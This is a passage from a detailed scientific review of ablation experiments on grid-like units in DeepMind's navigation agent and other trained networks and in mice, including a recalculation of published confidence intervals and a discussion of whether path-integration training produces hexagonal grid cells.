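The agent reached the goal less often. When Banino and colleagues silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in its goal grid code, its average score was about 17 per cent lower than when they silenced a random quarter. This is the study's most direct evidence that the agent used its grid-like units, but it comes from a single trained agent. The size of the effect is also much less certain than the published interval suggests.

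### How the ablation worked

An agent that has always received a complete goal code may fail badly when part of it is missing, no matter which part. Banino and colleagues therefore trained a new agent. Every 100 training steps, they drew a random mask that set 20 per cent of the goal code's 256 units (about 51) to zero. The policy network had to learn to find the goal from the remaining units. This masking was separate from the dropout inside the path-integration network.

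After training, the researchers chose the agent with the best score over 100 episodes and calculated the gridness of every unit in its linear layer. They then tested this agent for 100 episodes in each of three conditions, silencing 64 units of the goal code each time. They appear to have used the square arena.

| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score | Correlation for decoded distance |
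|---|---|---|
| The 64 most grid-like | 126.1 | 0.38 |
| 64 at random, sparing head direction units | 152.5 | 0.45 |
| 64 patchy units that are not grid-like | 151.7 | Not reported |

The patchy units came from a pool of 174. Each had between 3 and 13 separate fields, the same range as the grid-like units, but a gridness score below the threshold of 0.37 and little preference for any direction. This control tests whether any unit with several fields would be equally important, even if the fields were arranged irregularly. Banino and colleagues also tried drawing a new set of 64 patchy units for every episode. They say the results were similar but do not give the scores.

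The main text of the accepted manuscript by Banino and colleagues attributes the score of 152.5 to silencing "non-grid units", but the supplement attributes it to random silencing, and the methods also describe a random selection. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because silencing the patchy units gave almost the same score.

### Recalculating the uncertainty

Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the agent's score by 26.4 points more than silencing random units did, a difference of between two and three goal visits per episode. The agent reached the goal about every 7.1 seconds, compared with every 5.9 seconds under random silencing. Banino and colleagues give an effect size of 0.38, which implies that scores within a condition had a standard deviation of about 69 points, so the two sets of scores overlap heavily. If they follow bell curves, an episode with random silencing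 would score higher than one with the grid-like units silenced about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

The published 95 per cent interval for the effect size is 0.34 to 0.42. Like the intervals for the double E-maze, it is too narrow for 100 episodes per condition, and the formula in the supplement does not produce it. For an effect size d and two groups of N₁ and N₂ episodes, the formula gives a standard error of

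SE = √[(N₁ + N₂)/(N₁N₂) + d²/(2(N₁ + N₂))].

The following steps are a recalculation, not a result from the paper:

1. The first term is 200/10,000 = 0.02.
2. The second term is 0.38²/400 = 0.00036.
3. Their sum is 0.02036, and its square root is about 0.143.
4. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, or 0.28.
5. The interval is therefore about 0.10 to 0.66.

Without the first term, the standard error is only 0.019 and the interval is 0.34 to 0.42, exactly as published. Other comparisons in the paper follow the same pattern:

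| Comparison | Effect size | Published interval | Second term only | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-like against random silencing | 0.38 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.10 to 0.66 |
| Grid cell agent against human player, goal-driven maze | 4.00 | 3.50 to 4.52 | 3.49 to 4.51 | 3.30 to 4.70 |
| Grid cell agent against A3C agent, goal-driven maze | 14.31 | 12.91 to 15.71 | 12.91 to 15.71 | 12.88 to 15.74 |

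Integer division may have caused the error. Banino and colleagues state that they compared the agents in Python. In Python 2, which was still common in 2018, dividing one whole number by a larger one gives zero, so 200/10,000 would have counted as zero. The second term contains a decimal number, so it would have remained in the sum. This is only a guess, since the code for the agent comparisons is not public.

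The corrected interval still excludes zero, so silencing the grid-like units probably harmed this agent more than random silencing did, but the extra harm could be anywhere from about 7 to 46 points. The comparison with the patchy units has the same effect size and corrected interval. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because both use the same 100 episodes with the grid-like units silenced. If the agent happened to get difficult goal locations in those episodes, both differences would be too large.

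Even the wider interval does not account for differences between trained agents. Another agent might rely on its grid-like units more, less or not at all.

### Distance and direction to the goal

Banino and colleagues used the same decoding method as for the intact agents to test whether the ablation also affected the vector information in the policy network. The correlation between predicted and true distance was 0.45 with random silencing (about 20 per cent of the variation in distance explained) and 0.38 with the grid-like units silenced (about 14 per cent).

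They estimated the difference at 0.08, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.13. The missing term did not affect this interval because they calculated it by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, but it still looks too narrow. The standard error of a correlation r from n independent cases is roughly (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). With 200 episodes per condition, this is about 0.057 for the higher correlation and 0.061 for the lower one, which gives an interval of about −0.08 to 0.24 for the difference.

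The four samples from each episode were only a few steps apart, so they contained little independent information. Even if all 800 samples were independent, the interval would reach down to about zero. Matching the goals and starting points across the two conditions could justify a narrower interval, but Banino and colleagues do not mention doing this. The evidence that the ablation weakened the distance signal is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowered the score.

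Banino and colleagues do not report how well they could decode direction after the ablation, although their methods describe collecting the necessary data. In their announcement of the work, they say that both distance and direction became less accurate. A figure for direction would be more useful than the one for distance, since direction is the better sign that an agent computes vectors.

### How comparable were the silenced groups?

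The three conditions each silenced 64 units, but these made up different shares of each kind. If the ablated agent had about 55 grid-like units, as the main agent did, silencing the top 64 removed all of them, along with about nine units below the threshold. The patchy control silenced 64 of 174 patchy units, or 37 per cent, leaving 110 active.

This matters if units of the same kind carry overlapping information. The remaining patchy units could have compensated for the silenced ones, but no grid-like units remained to do the same. The result could occur even if a single grid-like unit were no more useful than a single patchy one. Silencing units a few at a time would have helped to test whether it is more useful, by showing how quickly the score falls as each group shrinks.

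The training masks may also have favoured the control conditions. Each mask covered 51 units, too few to include all 55 grid-like units, and on average it would have included about 11 of them. The policy network was therefore trained extensively with about a fifth of its grid-like units missing, but never with all of them missing. Random silencing during the test was much closer to the training conditions, since it removed a quarter of the units instead of a fifth. Some of the extra harm from silencing the grid-like units may therefore have come from a pattern of damage that was absent from training. A stricter control would silence another complete group of about 64 units whose activity maps resemble one another in some way other than gridness.

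Banino and colleagues matched the patchy units to the grid-like ones by number of fields, but they do not mention matching them by how strongly they influenced the policy network. A unit has more influence if its activity varies widely or its connections have large weights. If the grid-like units had more influence, silencing them would harm the agent's performance more even if their hexagonal pattern made no difference.

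Another difference is that both controls spared head direction units, while the targeted ablation silenced the units with the highest gridness whether or not they also responded to direction. In the stand-alone network, 14 of the 129 grid-like units also responded to direction, and the same proportion here would be about six units. This difference probably had little effect, because the goal code stores the direction the agent faced when it arrived at the goal, which the agent does not need for the return trip.

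Throughout the test, the policy network still received the complete current grid code. This was a reasonable way to test vector-based navigation, since an agent cannot compare two codes if the relevant part of one is missing. However, the test does not show how much the grid-like units in the current code contributed. Banino and colleagues could have silenced those units without disrupting path integration, because the LSTM that tracks position receives no input from the linear layer. It would have continued as before while the policy network received the current code with those units silenced.

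### Comparison with no goal code at all

The agent trained without a goal grid code averaged 123.2 points, compared with 112.1 for the plain A3C agent. The full formula gives an interval of about −0.07 to 0.49 for the effect size, which includes zero, so the data do not clearly show a difference between the two agents.

The agent without a goal code could in principle have stored one itself, because its policy network received both the reward and the current grid code. The network's LSTM could have kept the code from when it received the reward and compared it with later ones. The agent's low score suggests that it did not learn to do this well. Much of the full agent's advantage therefore depended on a built-in feature that saved the grid code at the goal and supplied it at every later step.

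With its grid-like units silenced, the agent scored 126.1, almost the same as the agent without a goal code. This was 17 per cent lower than its score when random units were silenced, but the effect looks much larger when measured against the agent without a goal code. The randomly ablated agent led that agent by only about 29 points, and silencing the grid-like units instead reduced the lead to about 3. By this measure, the grid-like units accounted for about nine-tenths of the benefit that remained after random silencing.

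The second comparison is less reliable because the two agents were trained separately. An agent trained without a goal code had a billion steps to develop another strategy, such as searching efficiently. The ablated agent had learned to rely on the goal code and may have followed a damaged version in the wrong direction. It could therefore have scored below 123 even if its remaining units carried some useful information. The wide interval of 7 to 46 points applies here too.

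Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the ablation agent's score with its goal code intact, which makes it hard to tell how much the grid-like units mattered. If this agent normally scored about 289, like the main agent, random silencing alone lowered its score by about 137 points and targeting the grid-like units lowered it by only 26 more, so most of the harm came from losing a quarter of the goal code, whichever units were in it. If training with masks had already reduced its normal score to about 160, random silencing did almost no harm, and silencing the grid-like units caused most of the loss.

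Banino and colleagues call the impact "relatively mild" and attribute this to the training masks. Their agent had a chance to become robust to missing units, which animals in lesion experiments usually do not have. They expected an agent without this training to fail catastrophically, but they do not report testing one.

The explanation is plausible for the total loss, but it does not fully explain the small difference between conditions. Training with random masks should protect an agent best against random silencing, which would make the difference larger. The small difference may instead mean that the patchy units also carried much of the information about the goal's position. A mild effect is also hard to reconcile with the announcement's claim that grid-like representations were "critical for vector-based navigation".

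### Testing the role of grid-like units in shortcuts

Banino and colleagues tested the effect of silencing the grid-like units by measuring how well the agent returned to a goal in an open arena. They report no such test in either of their shortcut mazes, and the extended data for those mazes compare only intact agents. We therefore don't know whether silencing the units would have stopped the agent from taking shortcuts. The open-arena result doesn't tell us, because an agent could learn to return across familiar ground without inferring a new route.

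A direct test could use a version of the double E-maze in which the goal's position varies enough that the nearest open door is not always the right one. Since DeepMind did not release the agent's code, the experimenters would first have to rebuild the agent. They would then train perhaps 20 agents with different starting weights and test all of them, not just the best. During training, they would mask anything from a few units to the entire goal code, so that the agents would be familiar with severe damage.

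After freezing the weights, they would open a corridor that the agents had never seen inside and record only each agent's first choice. They would compare the following conditions:

- an intact goal code
- all grid-like units silenced
- an equal number of patchy units silenced, matched for their influence on the policy network
- a random set of the same size silenced
- the entire goal code silenced.

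The same agents would also need a test with the new corridor closed. Suppose silencing the grid-like units reduced shortcut choices from 80 to 50 per cent but correct choices between familiar routes only from 95 to 90 per cent, while silencing the patchy units reduced both by only five percentage points. The grid-like units would then seem to have a particular role in shortcuts. If silencing them impaired familiar and new routes equally, they would more likely be part of a general memory for the goal.

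Each episode gives only one first choice, so the experimenters would need about 80 episodes per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in one agent at the 5 per cent significance level. They should then calculate the uncertainty across agents, treating each agent's average effect as one observation.

Another test would swap activity between goal codes instead of setting units to zero. Banino and colleagues have shown that replacing the whole goal code can send the agent to a false goal. In the double E-maze, experimenters could combine the grid-like units' activity from a goal on the left with all the other units' activity from a goal on the right. The agent should turn left if it relies mainly on the grid-like units and right if it relies mainly on the others. Repeating the test with an equal number of patchy units would show whether swapping any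 group of that size has the same effect.

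## What have ablations in other networks and in animals shown?

Ablations in artificial networks suggest that units with high gridness scores contribute little more to tracking position than other units do. By contrast, rodents with disrupted grid cells are worse at path integration, but the manipulations affected more than grid cells. The experiments also differ in how much the rest of the system could adapt to the damage.

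### Pruning a path-integration network

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed units from a network trained to track its position in a square arena. The network had 4,096 recurrent units. It received a starting position and then only velocities, and learned to predict the activity of 512 simulated place cells. It had no goal and chose no actions. Schøyen and colleagues trained it in three environments of the same shape, each with its own random arrangement of place cells.

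Each path lasted 20 steps of 20 milliseconds, or 0.4 seconds. At the average simulated speed, the agent covered about 40 cm in that time. The most grid-like units had a spacing of about 84 cm, so the network usually had to track movement over only about half that distance.

To group similar units, Schøyen and colleagues rotated each unit's activity map through a full circle and recorded how well it matched the original at each angle. A clustering algorithm then sorted the units into 18 groups by these profiles. Three groups contained band-like units, with the stripes in each group running at about 60 degrees to those in the others. They combined these three groups into one population of 604 units, which they call toroidal cells.

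The comparison set was the 604 units with the highest total gridness across the three environments. Only 56 units belonged to both sets, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 89. The overlap is small partly because stripes, by definition, lower the gridness score. The comparison set had no minimum score, so it may have included some only weakly grid-like units.

The researchers silenced, or "pruned", units by setting the weights of their velocity and recurrent inputs to zero. They removed units ten at a time, choosing at random from the toroidal population, the high-gridness set or the whole network. After each removal, they measured the error in the network's position estimate at the 20th step. They repeated this 30 times for each set and plotted the median error against the number of units removed, using the intact network and an untrained one for comparison.

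Removing high-gridness units increased path-integration error about as fast as removing random units, while removing toroidal units increased it faster. Removing 200 toroidal units, about a third of that population and 5 per cent of the network, almost eliminated the network's ability to path-integrate.

Of the 4,096 units, 954 were never active anywhere. If random pruning removed these in proportion, about 47 of every 200 units removed were already silent, and pruning only active units at random would probably have done more damage. Removing the high-gridness units did about as much harm as the random pruning that included silent units, so they may have mattered slightly less than the average active unit.

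On average, 200 randomly selected units included about 29 toroidal units, and 200 units from the high-gridness set included about 19. Both ablations therefore left most of the toroidal population in place, which also helps explain why the first two curves were similar.

### Testing for a torus

A torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. A population's activity traces this shape if it returns to the same state after the agent has moved one period in either of two directions. Schøyen and colleagues tested for it as follows:

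1. They divided the arena into 64 by 64 bins and listed the average activity of every unit in the population for each bin. Each bin thus became a point in a space with as many dimensions as there were units.
2. They reduced this space to six dimensions, keeping the directions in which the points varied most.
3. They kept the 3,000 points that lay in the densest neighbourhoods, because outliers can distort the result.
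4. They measured the holes in the resulting cloud of points with a method called persistent homology.

One way to picture persistent homology is to draw a small ball around every point and let all the balls grow. If the points lie on a circle, neighbouring balls soon touch and enclose a hole, which lasts until the balls are large enough to fill it. Holes that reflect the overall shape persist longer than those caused by noise, which fill quickly. A torus has two independent loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube, and a single hollow space inside the tube.

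The toroidal population had this signature in all three environments, while the high-gridness units formed no simple shape. The torus remained after 200 random units were removed, but removing 50 toroidal units made one of its holes less persistent, and removing 200 of them broke the torus down.

Schøyen and colleagues conclude from this that the torus is the structure that carries out path integration. The evidence is suggestive, but removing 200 band-like units both breaks the torus and takes away a large amount of information about position. An experimenter could separate these effects only by removing equally influential units while leaving the torus intact. The test also used activity averaged by position, so it describes the units' maps, not how the network moves from one state to the next.

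Ablating two small clusters of units resembling border cells also strongly affected the position error, which suggests that the band-like units were not the only important ones. Schøyen and colleagues did not pursue these clusters because they contained few units. The 30 repetitions appear to vary the choice of units within one trained network, so they do not show how much another network would depend on its band-like units.

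With 100 high-gridness units removed, the error stayed almost flat from the first step to the last. If these units helped to add up movements, the error should have grown with each step. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that they instead help to convert the network's internal state into place cell activity. But the paths lasted less than half a second, which left little time for errors to build up, so a longer test might have shown some growth.

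### Silencing units after the recurrent layer

Schøyen and colleagues note that an earlier experiment had a similar outcome. In 2021, another group trained two kinds of gated recurrent network, one of them an LSTM, and both also learned to predict place cell activity from velocity. In a layer of 4,096 units, the group silenced every unit with a gridness score above 0.3, which was 21 to 24 per cent of the layer. As a control, they silenced 100 random sets of the same number of lower-scoring units.

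Performance fell by at most about 4 per cent in any condition. In one network, silencing the grid-like units did slightly more harm than silencing the other units, and in the LSTM it did slightly less. The difference largely disappeared when the experimenters raised the threshold to include only the most regular maps. Results for border-like units were similar.

The position of the silenced layer helps explain these small effects. It came after the recurrent circuit and did not feed back into it, much like the linear layer in the DeepMind agent. The circuit could therefore keep tracking position even when the experimenters silenced a quarter of the units that passed its result to the output. Schøyen and colleagues instead removed recurrent units, whose loss affects every later step. This may be why removing a twentieth of their network had a much larger effect than silencing a fifth of this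 layer.

### Spatial units in networks that do not navigate

Units that look spatial can also appear in networks that were not trained for navigation. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) showed views of a virtual laboratory to several networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. The views came from 289 locations, with 24 directions at each. Many units met standard criteria for place, head direction or border cells, even in networks with random, untrained weights.

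Luo and colleagues then fitted linear decoders that predicted location, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the units' activity. They removed growing shares of the most place-like, direction-sensitive or border-like units and fitted new decoders to the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, and removing random units gave similar results. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoders reduced accuracy more, although the new decoders could still recover some spatial information.

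*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* did not examine grid-like units, as one referee pointed out. Another referee objected that decoding position from a large number of units is not a strong test of spatial cognition. This referee wrote that the researchers would have to make the network navigate and then lesion its spatial units to show that those units are superfluous. The authors replied that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis against which claims about special cell types should be tested, not as a model of the brain.

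The result shows that a unit's map is weak evidence of its function, and that many other units can carry the same information. But fitting a new decoder after each removal lets the system compensate for the loss. A navigation agent with fixed weights cannot do this, so it may depend on particular units even if others contain the same information.

### Removing units that encode the target

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) removed units from navigation agents. Each agent performed one of two tasks in simulated rooms. In object search, the agent had to find a named type of object, such as a bowl. In the point-goal task, it had to reach given coordinates and received the target's distance and direction at every step. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 512 gated recurrent units.

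Dwivedi and colleagues selected units by what they encoded, without looking for grid-like maps. They recorded the layer's activity while the agents followed paths a person had chosen, and trained decision trees to predict facts from it, such as whether the target was visible, how far away it was, and whether the agent could move forward. They then ranked the units by how much each contributed to a prediction.

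The researchers removed each unit by fixing its activity at its average value. This disrupts the network less than setting the activity to zero, because the next layer still receives a typical level of input and loses only the information carried by changes in the unit's activity.

In object search, the intact agent found the target in about 46 per cent of episodes. Removing the ten units most relevant to the target's visibility made its routes much less efficient, whereas removing 50 random units had little effect. The success rate also began to fall as more of the target-visibility units were removed. Removing units that encoded obstacles also made the routes less efficient, but the agent found the target more often, perhaps because it explored more.

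The point-goal agent reached its target in about 88 per cent of episodes. Dwivedi and colleagues found that removing 50 random units or 50 obstacle units barely affected its success rate. Removing the 50 units that best predicted its distance from the starting point reduced that rate almost to zero. Six of these units were also among the best predictors of distance to the target, and removing only those six drastically reduced success.

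So an agent with hundreds of units can depend on about 1 per cent of them. But these six units probably passed on information that the agent received directly at every step. The experiment does not show that they computed a vector to the goal, and Dwivedi and colleagues did not test whether any units were grid-like.

As with the "vector" units of Lan and colleagues (2025), the experimenters chose units closely tied to the task before removing them, which favours a large effect. Selecting units by gridness avoids this bias, but the regularity of a unit's map may have little to do with how strongly the unit influences the output.

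### Damage to grid cells in animals

Experimenters cannot silence an animal's grid cells without affecting anything else. Dorrell and Whittington review three kinds of evidence that disrupting these cells impairs path integration.

The crudest manipulation is a lesion of the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells lie. Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies in which such lesions impaired path integration. A lesion also destroys head direction cells, border cells and many neurons of no standard type in the damaged area, and it cuts off a major input to the hippocampus. Luo and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which damage to the hippocampal system did not consistently cause specific navigation problems, including one from 2014 in which entorhinal lesions only partly disrupted memory for places.

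The second kind of evidence comes from mice genetically modified to model Alzheimer's disease. These mice have disrupted grid cells, and Ying and colleagues found that they were also worse at path integration. But the modifications don't affect only grid cells, so both problems could have a common cause elsewhere in the brain. According to Dorrell and Whittington, people with a genetic risk of Alzheimer's also show disrupted grid coding long before other symptoms, but this is a correlation, since nobody manipulated their grid cells.

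Gil and colleagues (2018) ran the most precise of these experiments. They removed NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, from the retro-hippocampal regions of mice, which include the entorhinal cortex and some of its neighbours. According to Dorrell and Whittington, this disrupted grid cells but left other spatially selective cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

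General damage is a much harder explanation to defend for this result than for the effect of a lesion. But the manipulation removed NMDA receptors from whole regions, not only from grid cells. Many synapses need these receptors to change with experience, so the mice may also have had trouble learning the task. Neurons whose firing has no obvious spatial pattern could also have changed without affecting the counts of place, border or head direction cells.

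Dorrell and Whittington's review originally called the behavioural evidence "specific and strong", which all three referees thought overstated it. One referee wrote that Gil and colleagues had done about as good a job as possible, but that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and other interpretations remain. The referee also noted that grid patterns weaken in large and three-dimensional environments, where animals can still path-integrate to some extent. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims and conceded that the manipulations were not perfectly precise. They still think the evidence as a whole favours path integration, and they cite 2026 work that explains grid cells in three dimensions as a series of two-dimensional patterns.

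Recordings of healthy animals avoid the problem of collateral damage. In the 2025 mouse study *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, the grid lattice shifted its anchor from the room to an object that mattered in the task while the mice navigated by their own movements. The direction of movement encoded by the grid cells also drifted, and this drift predicted which way the mice headed. This links grid cells to homing on individual trips, which a comparison of group averages cannot do. But the drift could have begun in the head direction system and affected both the grid cells and the animal's choice, so the recordings do not show that grid cells steered the mice.

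### How the cases compare

| Case | What the experimenters removed | What they measured | Chance to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind agent, 2018 | The 64 most grid-like units in the goal code | Return to a remembered goal | Practice with random units missing |
| Gated networks, 2021 | Units with gridness above 0.3, after the recurrent circuit | Position error | None |
| Schøyen and colleagues | High-gridness, toroidal or random recurrent units | Position error after 20 steps | None |
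| Luo and colleagues | Place-like, directional or border-like units | Accuracy of decoding | A new decoder after each removal |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Units relevant to the target or to obstacles, or random ones | Success and efficiency in reaching a target | None |
| Gil and colleagues | NMDA receptors in several regions, which disrupted grid cells | Path integration by mice | Ordinary learning and compensation in the brain |

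Across the network results, grid-like units were not especially important for estimating position, whether they were in the recurrent circuit or after it. The DeepMind agent is the exception in the table, since silencing its grid-like units did more harm than silencing other units. But the experimenters silenced them in the agent's memory of a goal, which the agent then had to use. Grid-like units could matter more for comparing two positions than for estimating one.

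A network with fixed weights cannot adapt to an ablation, so it may fail without certain units even though it could have learned the task without them. Its failure shows that the network relied on those units, but not that the task requires them. To test whether the task requires them, an experimenter would have to train networks that never develop such units. Li and colleagues came close to this when they trained a network with place cells in only part of the arena.

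In animals, compensation can hide the effect of losing grid cells. If other neurons take over, a mouse that once relied on its grid cells may navigate normally when tested a month after they fail. Schøyen and colleagues suggest measuring path integration repeatedly after the damage, because an error that jumps and then declines would be a sign of compensation. But if other neurons take over too quickly to show up in the tests, the animal would seem never to have needed its grid cells.

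### Why path-integration error does not measure shortcut use

Path-integration error is the distance between where a network or animal estimates it is and where it really is. To take a new shortcut, an agent needs a good estimate of its position, but it must also remember where the goal is, work out the direction to it, and act on that direction when an opening appears. Schøyen and colleagues' network could not do the last three because it had no goal and no actions.

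Agents can track their position without navigating well to a goal, and can reach a goal without tracking their position. The DeepMind agent without a goal code could track its position but scored poorly, while some of Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents reached an unmarked goal by sight without any path integration.

A larger error also need not change the choice of route. For example, an agent might have a goal 3 m due east and a choice between an east door and a north door. A 20 cm error in its estimated position would shift the direction it computes by at most about 4 degrees, so it should still choose the east door. At 40 cm from the goal, the same error could turn its heading by 30 degrees. An ablation could therefore double the average position error without affecting the choice of door, but still make the agent miss a small target.

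Homing is closer to a shortcut, since an animal that wanders out and returns in a straight line may cross ground it has never visited. But the animal needs only a single running total of its movements, which always gives the way back to the start. A shortcut between two other places, such as the bakery and the station in the earlier example, requires it to combine two remembered positions. Mice with disrupted grid cells might fail at homing because their running total is inaccurate, so the failure would not show whether they can combine positions.

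A shortcut test like those proposed earlier for agents could separate the two. Such mice would be tested in a lit maze with clear landmarks, where they do not need path integration to know where they are. If they recognised both places but still chose the wrong corridor more often than healthy mice, the disruption would seem to affect how they relate known places to each other, not only how they track their own movements.

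## Does path integration produce grid-like units, or do the modeller's choices?

Training a network to path-integrate is usually not enough to give it grid-like units. Such units tend to appear when the modeller also chooses a particular kind of position target, or restricts the network's activity or connections in certain ways. Both sides of the main dispute accept that these choices matter, but they disagree about whether they are reasonable assumptions about the brain or a way of building in a pattern researchers already knew about.

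### Square lattices from a network trained on coordinates

At about the same time as the DeepMind work, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network to turn a series of velocities into a pair of coordinates, with no simulated place cells. According to *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, 2025), Cueva and Wei also added noise and constraints on the network's "energy". Some units developed periodic maps and others developed band-like ones. However, Dorrell and Whittington note that the lattices were often square, so they would not count as grid-like.

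Cueva and Wei used units with a tanh function, which gives values between −1 and 1. Unlike neurons' firing rates, these values can be negative, and this difference mattered for the shape of the lattice.

### How centre-surround targets lead to hexagons

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, asked why trained networks develop repeating maps at all, and what makes the maps square, hexagonal or shapeless. They extended the theory in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Their networks learned to predict simulated place cells with a centre-surround shape. Such a cell is most active at its centre and falls below its baseline in a ring around it. At distance d from the centre, its activity is

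p(d) = a·exp(−d²/2σ²) − b·exp(−d²/2τ²),

where σ is the width of the centre and τ, which is larger, is the width of the surround. The derivation then has four steps:

1. **Main components.** The network has to rebuild the activity of all the place cells from weighted sums of its own units' activity. With a limited number of units, the best it can do is represent the spatial patterns that account for most of the variation in the targets. These are the leading eigenvectors of the correlation matrix Σ(x, x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x)·pᵢ(x′), which measures how similar the targets are at two positions. During training, each pattern grows at a rate that depends on its eigenvalue, so the leading ones come to dominate.
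2. **Plane waves.** If the place cells all have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, the similarity of two positions depends only on the displacement between them. Away from the walls, the eigenvectors of such a matrix are plane waves, which look like parallel stripes.
3. **One wavelength.** With ordinary Gaussian place cells, the longest waves grow fastest, which leads to nearly uniform activity. A surround cancels the long waves, while very short waves are weak because each field is smooth. Waves of an intermediate length therefore win.
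4. **Three directions.** Waves of the best length grow equally fast in every direction, so the targets alone do not settle the shape of the lattice. If activity cannot be negative, the best combination is three waves 60 degrees apart, which add up to a triangular lattice.

The third step can be worked out exactly when the centre and the surround have equal total weight. The best wavelength is then 2π/k, where

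k² = 2·ln(τ²/σ²)/(τ² − σ²).

For a centre 12 cm wide and a surround 24 cm wide, this gives a wavelength of about 78 cm. Three such waves form a lattice whose spacing is 2/√3 times the wavelength, or about 91 cm. The modeller therefore sets the spacing by choosing the width of the place cells.

A short calculation explains the fourth step. A sum of waves goes below zero in places, so a non-negative unit has to add a constant to lift its lowest point to zero. The constant is the same everywhere and gives no information about position, but it uses up some of the unit's limited activity. For waves of height 1:

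| Combination | Lowest point | Constant needed | Spatial variance | Variance divided by constant squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Two waves at 90° (square lattice) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Three waves at 60° (triangular lattice) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Three waves at 60 degrees have a shallow lowest point because wherever two of them are at their lowest, the third is at its highest. The triangular lattice therefore gives the most variation for a given constant. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues made a similar efficiency argument in 2016, and Sorscher and colleagues reached the same result by analysing how waves interact in groups of three.

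Without the constraint, the shape of the arena can determine the type of lattice. A square arena favours square lattices because only certain waves fit neatly into it. The square maps from Cueva and Wei's tanh units are consistent with this, but their network was trained to output coordinates, so the derivation does not strictly apply to it.

None of the four steps involves velocity. They describe the best way to represent a set of place cells, whether or not the network has to update its position. According to Dorrell and Whittington, however, when modellers optimise a code for centre-surround place cells without path integration, the lattices fall into two groups turned 30 degrees from each other, an arrangement researchers have not seen in animals. With path integration added, the lattices line up as they do in a real module. Path integration thus seems to explain the lattices' shared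 orientation, but not their hexagonal shape.

### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tried to estimate how often networks that learn to path-integrate also develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated 2.2 m square arena. The networks differed in their type of recurrent layer, activation function, training algorithm, dropout, random starting weights and position target. The targets were Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, or the activity of Gaussian place cells or centre-surround cells.

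They used generous criteria, counting a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above the threshold, which was 0.8 in the comparison between targets. They also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid-like units before. A network needed a position error below 10 cm to count as successful at path integration.

Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few developed grid-like units (the text gives no percentages). Networks trained to output coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian place cells did not develop them, and neither did most of those trained on centre-surround targets. The DeepMind network appears to be an exception because it developed grid-like units with targets that had no surround, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that this depended on dropout.

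Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the papers by Sorscher and colleagues described centre-surround cells made from two Gaussians of equal height, but the code scaled each Gaussian so that its values across all the place cells added up to 1. Without that scaling, a surround twice as wide as the centre and equally high has four times the total weight, so it no longer cancels the long waves. By the formula for p(d), uniform activity then has about 100 times the weight of the best periodic wave. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version described in the papers, no grid-like units appeared.

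Next they varied the relative heights of the two Gaussians within the range where the theory of Sorscher and colleagues predicts lattices. No lattices appeared outside that range, as predicted, but most networks inside it scored no better than smoothed random noise with its negative values removed. In a denser search of 1,086 runs, only one scored higher than networks trained on the version in the code. In that run, the centre Gaussian was about 3.57 times as high as the surround, close to the ratio of 4 at which a surround twice as wide has the same total weight as the centre. Two other runs with the same settings but different random starting weights failed.

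Even the networks that did develop grid-like units lacked other features of grid cells:

- Almost all of them had a single module, whereas rats have several.
- The spacing of the lattice depended on the width of the simulated place cells. When the researchers varied this width smoothly, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the ratio of about 1.4 found in rats.
- The grid-like units disappeared when the place cells became more realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the cells several fields each and a range of widths from 6 cm to 1 m. The networks still tracked position accurately.

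The last result most weakens the claim that the networks explain the brain, because the derivation requires place cells of one shape spread evenly over the arena. Real place cells vary in size and cluster around walls, landmarks and rewards.

Comparisons between targets are more informative than the overall share of networks with grid-like units, because they show which choices affect whether such units appear. The overall share depends on how many runs the experimenters devote to each target, and a sweep with more coordinate targets would have produced an even smaller share. Nobody knows what mixture of settings would represent a typical path integrator.

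Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that finding a brain-like code in a trained network does not identify the brain's objective, because several objectives can lead to the same code. They also argue that a single objective can have several good solutions, so a network may learn a different one from the brain.

This also limits what a close match with brain recordings can show. Networks trained on centre-surround targets had predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, despite having few grid-like units. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the comparison favoured networks with more varied maps, because these give a linear model more patterns to combine when fitting the recordings. They trained five types of network, with five runs for each combination of type and unit function, and found that the types with more varied maps had the higher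 published scores, which they describe as preliminary evidence.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the sweep agreed with their theory, since hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, thousands of failures with coordinates or Gaussian place cells are not evidence against the theory, because it never predicted lattices in those cases.

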